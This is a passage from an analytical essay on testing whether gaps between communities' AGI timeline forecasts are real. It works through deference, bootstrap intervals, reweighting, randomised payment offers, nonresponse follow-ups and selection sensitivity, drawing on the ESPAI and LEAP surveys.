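To see how much deference could matter, suppose that everyone in a community copies one of k people who think independently, and let wⱼ be the share who copy person j. The effective number of opinions is

n_eff = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²).

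If 100 people copy ten thinkers in equal numbers, the community has ten independent opinions. If 50 people copy one thinker and the other 50 divide equally among the remaining nine, it has the equivalent of only 3.6.

If a reader counted 100 independent opinions, with a typical wait of 20 years and the same spread as in the ESPAI, the 95% interval for the typical wait would be about 17 to 24 years. With 10 opinions, it would be about 11 to 36 years. Both intervals cover only chance variation among the thinkers, who could all be wrong for the same reason.

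A random sample of 100 members measures a community's beliefs just as well when most of them copied their views from someone else. Deference matters when the reader takes the community's agreement as evidence about when AGI will arrive. A gap between two communities can be a real difference in opinion and still reflect only a disagreement between two small sets of influential people.

Deference can also make a community look more certain by narrowing the spread of its members' forecasts. Suppose everyone in a community with a median of 20 years moves halfway towards that median on a log scale. The median stays the same, but the range from the 15th to the 85th percentile shrinks from 7–53 years to 12–33. If a second community, with a median of 30 years, does the same, the chance that a random member of the first gives an earlier date than a random member of the second rises from 62% to 73%.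 Deference then makes the communities look more distinct, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Deferring to a specialist is often sensible for an individual with little time to study the question. Convergence Analysis reports that in the 2022 tournament, the general existential-risk experts' median probability for 2050 was 48%, almost the same as the AI specialists' 46%. The general experts, who study risks such as nuclear war or pandemics, may have deferred to the AI specialists, or both groups may have found the same arguments convincing. If the general experts deferred, their agreement adds little evidence.

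Convergence Analysis also advises caution about the similarity between published forecasts, most of which had medians 10 to 40 years away when it reviewed them in 2024. One possible cause is an information cascade, in which people follow earlier forecasts instead of their own evidence. Another is forecasters' tendency, known as Platt's law, to put human-level AI about 30 years away no matter when they are asked.

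Forecasters' AGI dates also tend to move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the published dates of individual forecasters. Only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have reacted separately to the same new AI systems, or some may have followed others.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), forecasters who extrapolate the length of coding tasks AI can complete may reach "vastly different predictions" from the same data because they disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate. The three researchers therefore added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue. Their dates moved only slightly earlier, but they became somewhat more confident. Using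 several methods is a better reason for confidence than hearing the same extrapolation from more people, but these methods are not fully independent, because the same three people chose them and use them to set a key quantity in the same model.

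## Ways to test whether a gap is real

Analysts can check a gap between two communities by ruling out other explanations one at a time. They can start with differences in the questions and in how answers were aggregated, which are visible in the published methods. They can leave selection for last because it involves people who gave no answers.

| Test | What it needs | What it gives | What it cannot fix |
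|---|---|---|---|
| Match event and assumption | Wording, question form and dates of both surveys | Two dates for the same event | Surveys with no question in common |
| Recompute with one pooling rule | Every respondent's answers | A gap without differences in calculation | Selection |
| Resample respondents | The same answers | An interval for the gap | Selection |
| Reweight | Traits of respondents and of the whole community | A gap with those traits in the right proportions | Selection on anything else |
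| Sensitivity calculation | The gap and the spread within each group | The strength of selection needed to explain the gap | Doubt about whether selection is that strong |

### Matching the questions and the arithmetic

An analyst should first look for a question that both communities answered in the same form and at about the same time. If one date, such as LEAP's 2050, is conditional on AGI arriving this century, the analyst can multiply the probabilities behind it by the chance that AGI does arrive this century.

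LEAP's 2026 survey included a well-matched comparison on a narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the research organisation METR. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Different definitions cannot explain these gaps, but differences in when people responded might. The survey opened on 20 April, and METR added a new model to its results on 8 May. If more superforecasters than experts responded after that, those superforecasters had evidence many experts lacked.

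The same groups almost agreed about the near future. Their median forecasts for the longest tasks AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 ranged only from 3 to 3.5 hours. The gap on one question therefore doesn't reliably predict the gap on another, even within a single survey.

The next step is to recalculate both communities' dates from the raw answers. The analyst fits the same type of curve to every respondent's answers, pools the curves within each community by the same rule, and reads off the dates at the same probabilities. Neither mean nor median pooling is clearly better, so it is worth trying both. If the communities change order between the two, the gap depends on the pooling rule.

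According to Grace and colleagues, 875 of the HLMI answers in the 2023 ESPAI came from the fixed-probabilities form. If the other survey used only that form, the ESPAI's date should be calculated from those answers alone.

### Resampling the respondents

A gap that remains after these steps could still be due to chance. The bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary if the organisers repeated both surveys. If community A has 100 respondents, a computer draws 100 times from them at random, and may draw the same person more than once. It does the same for B, recalculates each community's date and subtracts one from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval for the gap. Each draw has to keep a person's three answers together, since they are not independent.

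The interval should be for the gap itself, because two groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is significant. Suppose that A and B have 100 respondents each, medians of 20 and 30 years, and answers as spread out as the ESPAI's. The separate 95% intervals for the medians would overlap, running from about 16 to 25 years for A and from 24 to 38 for B. But the interval for the ratio of B's median to A's would run from about 1.1 to 2.1, which excludes 1. B's median is probably longer than A's, but it could be a tenth longer or twice as long.

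Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap test to compare the 2022 and 2023 waves of the ESPAI. After trimming extreme answers, they found that among people given fixed probabilities, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). They made 39 such comparisons, covering tasks and occupations as well as HLMI and FAOL. Thirteen were significant at the 5% level, all toward earlier dates, whereas chance alone would produce about two. This is good evidence that the respondents' answers changed.

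The bootstrap can't detect nonresponse bias, because the computer draws only from people who answered.

### Reweighting to known shares

Reweighting gives more influence to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. If a group makes up a share W of the community and a share s of the sample, each respondent from that group gets a weight of W / s. The pooled probability for each year is the weighted average of the respondents' probabilities.

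This works if, within each group, the people who answered have the same opinions as those who did not. In the following example, they don't. Industry workers are 30% of a community but 20% of its survey sample. In both industry and academia, 10% of people are concerned about AI risk, and they are three times as likely as others to answer the survey. 80% of concerned people think AI by 2040 is likely, compared with 40% of other academics and 50% of other industry workers.

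| | Academics | Industry workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the community | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Expect AI by 2040, whole community | 44% | 53% | 46.7% |
| Expect AI by 2040, respondents | 50% | 57.5% | 51.5% |

Restoring industry workers to 30% changes the survey's result to

0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 57.5% = 52.3%,

which is further from the truth than the original 51.5%. The shortage of industry workers had been hiding part of the error from the surplus of concerned people, and the weights removed only the shortage.

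In terms of the earlier covariance formula, the bias left after reweighting is

W₁ × Cov₁ / p̄₁ + W₂ × Cov₂ / p̄₂ + …,

where Cov₁ is the covariance between opinion and willingness to answer within group 1, and p̄₁ is that group's response rate. Weights change how many academics and industry workers count, but they do nothing about which academics answered.

Weighting by concern itself would solve the problem in this example, but the analyst would need to know how common concern is among all researchers, including those who don't answer surveys. LEAP's organisers had a partial substitute for this information because they could look up which people on their original lists had ties to effective altruism.

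A commenter on Grace's announcement of the 2023 results asked for a weighted version, though they expected weighting to have little effect. Weighting would still be useful because it would correct known imbalances and show how much they affect the forecast date. Even if the date changed little, the remaining bias could still be large.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) directly compared the outcomes of survey participants and nonparticipants, which is rarely possible. It linked a labour market survey to official records covering the whole population and found large differences between the two groups, which persisted after correction for observable characteristics. The same check is impossible for AGI timelines because no register records when AI researchers expect AGI.

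### Comparing people offered different payments

Organisers can get evidence about people who would otherwise not respond by offering money to one randomly chosen group of invitees and nothing to another. Because the groups are random, they should have the same opinions on average before anyone answers. If payment brings in more people and the paid group's answers are different, there is selection by opinion, unless the money itself changed what people wrote.

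Let r₀ and r₁ be the response rates without and with payment, and M₀ and M₁ the average answers. The average answer of people who take part only when paid is

(r₁M₁ − r₀M₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

The formula assumes that anyone who would answer without payment would also answer if paid. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) justifies a similar assumption by arguing that incentives compensate for a lack of other reasons to take part. It also describes a controversy over whether incentives affect the quality of answers. If they do, the two groups would be harder to compare.

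The payment pilot in the 2023 ESPAI was an experiment of this kind. Grace and colleagues report that the group offered $50 had "substantially higher response rates" than the unpaid group, but they do not compare the two groups' answers. Nobody else appears to have published that comparison.

The organisers ended the experiment early by offering the reward to the unpaid group too. An analyst would therefore have to discard any answers that group gave after learning of the offer, probably within about a week. AI Impacts also let many participants choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation, but in some countries only the donation was available. If this drew more people from some regions than others, the analyst would need to compare paid and unpaid respondents within each region.

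The two-type example from earlier gives an idea of what the comparison could show. Suppose that 8% of the unpaid group answered and 55% of them expected AI by 2040, while 15% of the paid group answered and 50% expected it. Among people who answered only because of the payment, the share would be

(0.15 × 50% − 0.08 × 55%) / 0.07 = 44%.

This suggests that reluctant people have later timelines, but the other 85% still have not answered. If they resemble the people who answered only when offered payment, the share for the whole community is about 45%. If instead opinion keeps changing with reluctance at the rate seen between the first 8% and the next 7%, the share falls to zero before half of the community has answered. Any estimate for the whole community has to assume how opinion changes with reluctance, and here that assumption affects the result more than the data do.

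The pilot groups were also small, with about 1,000 people in each. At the response rates above, roughly 50 unpaid and 93 paid people would have answered the HLMI question, and the margin of error on the five-point difference would be about 17 points. Even if the organisers had split all 20,066 addresses between the two offers, the margin would have been about five points. The comparison is still worth making because it could reveal very strong selection, but a null result would be only weak evidence against selection.

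Equal answers from people offered payment and people not offered it would not prove that selection is absent, even in a huge sample. Suppose concerned people are three times as likely as others to respond. If payment doubles everyone's chance of responding, that ratio stays the same, and both groups' answers have the same bias.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of professors that randomly varied incentives and reminders. About 1.9% of those who got neither completed it, compared with 4.5% of those who got both incentives and both reminders. The researchers used this variation for a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to answer and adjusts for the link between that likelihood and the answers. This is the closest parallel to the ESPAI, but it has the same weakness, since more than 95% of even the most encouraged professors did not complete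 the survey.

Dutz and colleagues developed a more flexible model, in which people can differ in two unobserved ways that affect whether they take part. In their labour-market survey, its estimates were closer to the official records than those from other methods. This is encouraging evidence for random payments, though from a different kind of survey.

The offers must also change the response rate noticeably. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examined a survey whose organisers had randomised an advance postcard, the study's title, the question order and the visibility of the enclosed incentive. Together these had no clear effect on response (p = 0.418), so the researchers did not use them to correct the results. The logos that Grace tried in 2022 would probably fail for the same reason, but the $50 offer in 2023 clearly changed the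 response rate.

### Late answers and intensive follow-up

Another test is to compare early respondents with those who answered only after reminders. Someone who answers only after the fourth reminder would have been a nonrespondent if the organisers had stopped at three. If later respondents expect AGI later, people who never answered may expect it later still. Most of the 2023 ESPAI's invitees received an invitation and four reminders, so an analyst with response times could compare five successive groups.

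However, late respondents are an imperfect substitute for people who never answer. Some were just busy, and may resemble people who answered at once more than people who dislike the survey.

More formal methods use the full record of contacts. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) treats each request as an influence on whether a person answers, and uses the timing of requests and responses to correct for selection. It shows that giving some people more reminders than others is not enough when responses depend on time. In the 2023 ESPAI, most invitees outside the pilot groups received a reminder on 17 October, and the pilot groups received one on 18 October. These randomly assigned differences might help with such an analysis, but they are small.

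A better way to learn about nonrespondents is to choose a small random sample of them and make a much greater effort to get answers. If r is the original response rate, M the respondents' average and M_f the average in the follow-up sample, the estimate for the community is

rM + (1 − r)M_f.

In the two-type example, 15% answered the original survey and 50% of them expected AI by 2040. Suppose the organisers follow up 200 of the others, all of them answer, and 43% expect AI by 2040. The estimate is

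0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 43% = 44%,

which is the true share. The margin of error is about six points, much larger than for the original survey, but the estimate no longer has nonresponse bias.

It is hard to get everyone in the follow-up sample to answer. If only half do, and nothing is known about the rest, the community's share could be anywhere from 26% to 68%. That is still much narrower than the range of 7.5% to 92.5% possible without the follow-up. Müller and Bostrom tried something similar but got answers from only three of 28 people, too few to learn much.

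The critic who objected to the ESPAI's response rate in 2024 proposed a related design, inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering them $100 each. If the response rate doubled to 30%, this would cost $120,000, less than paying 2,778 respondents $50 each. Grace replied that she had tried offering $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. The critic doubted that the payment had caused a fall and asked whether the difference was significant. Neither gave figures for the effect.

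Doubling the response rate would reduce the bias only if it changed the mix of respondents. In the two-type example, if 45% of concerned researchers and 28% of the others answered, the survey result would be 46% instead of 50%.

Grace later suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Offering $500 each to a follow-up sample of 200 would cost at most $100,000, about what she says the organisers spent on payments for a whole survey. A random sample of nonrespondents would be a better use of the money than another few thousand answers from people already willing to take part.

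### How strong selection would have to be

Without such a follow-up, an analyst can still calculate how strong selection would have to be to explain a gap, and judge whether that is plausible. Suppose two communities have the same true median wait of 30 years, and the logarithms of their members' waits have a standard deviation of 0.95, as in the ESPAI. One survey correctly reports 30 years, but the other reports 20 because people who expect AGI sooner are more likely to answer.

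Let a person's probability of answering be proportional to t^(−a), where t is the wait until their 50% date. A larger a means that response falls more steeply as the date gets later. If the logarithms of the waits follow a normal curve, this kind of selection multiplies the median by exp(−aσ²) and leaves the spread unchanged. To reduce the median from 30 years to 20, a must be

a = ln(30 / 20) / 0.95² = 0.45.

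The 15th and 85th percentiles of the true waits are about 11 and 80 years. People at the first must therefore be

(80 / 11)^0.45 = 2.4

times as likely to answer as people at the second. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 21% of people who expect AI in 11 years would answer, 14% of those who say 30 years and 9% of those who say 80.

| Reported median, if the true median is 30 years | How many times as likely people at 11 years are to answer as people at 80 |
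|---|---|
| 27 years | 1.3 |
| 25 years | 1.5 |
| 20 years | 2.4 |
| 15 years | 4.5 |

The ESPAI's 2042 and LEAP's 2050 are 16 and 24 years from 2026, a ratio of 2 to 3. If the two surveys matched in every other respect, selection would explain the gap only if it had lengthened or shortened one survey's timeline by about that ratio.

The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups in the 2023 ESPAI were roughly 1.5-fold. To compare selection by date more closely with these differences, the analyst can split the community into two groups at its median date. In the 20-year case, the earlier half would be twice as likely to answer as the later half. Selection by date would therefore have to be somewhat stronger than any the organisers measured by employer, gender, citations or region.

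This makes selection unlikely to explain all of such a gap, but does not rule it out, because selection by opinion may not show up in demographic traits. The measured differences also describe only the ESPAI, and the other survey may have its own bias. If one survey attracts people who expect AGI early and the other attracts people who expect it late, a ratio of only 1.6 between the same two percentiles in each survey is enough. The first would then report about 24 years and the second 37, again a ratio of 1.5.

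Groups can also respond at very different rates with little effect on dates. In LEAP, people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.3 times as likely to take part as other experts, which doubled their share of the panel. That alone would reduce the panel's typical wait by a third only if the typical wait among people with those ties were about one-nineteenth of the other experts'. The 2.4 in the table applies instead to cases where people's timelines themselves affect whether they take part.

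The required ratio of response rates also depends on the spread. If the standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 0.95, people at the 15th percentile would need to be only 1.8 times as likely to respond as people at the 85th.

### What the available data allow

Anyone can run several of these tests on the 2023 ESPAI, because Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers and the full questionnaire. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts invites readers to use Adamczewski's code for their own analyses. The code comes with the source data, automated tests and settings for changing the method, whereas the earlier analysis relied on files that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order.

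An analyst could use these materials to calculate the HLMI date with either pooling rule, add a bootstrap interval and compare respondents who had thought a lot about HLMI's timing with those who had not. The analyst could also reweight by region, though the population shares would come from the organisers' sample of public profiles. Comparing the payment groups, or late respondents with earlier ones, would require records of which offer each person received and when they answered, and the journal article does not specify whether the anonymised data include them.

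Adamczewski's flexible curves rely on a paid service. He has stored its output for the ESPAI, so anyone can reproduce his results for free, but researchers who add answers from another community would probably have to pay or use gamma curves.

The main obstacle to testing a gap is limited access to the other community's data. The Forecasting Research Institute has published LEAP's AGI dates as group medians. An analyst can calculate the ESPAI's median dates for 25%, 50% and 75%, which removes the difference in pooling without more data from LEAP. But mean pooling, a bootstrap interval and new weights for LEAP all require the panelists' individual answers. Without them, an analyst has to assume even for the sensitivity calculation that LEAP's experts disagree about AGI as widely as the ESPAI's respondents do.
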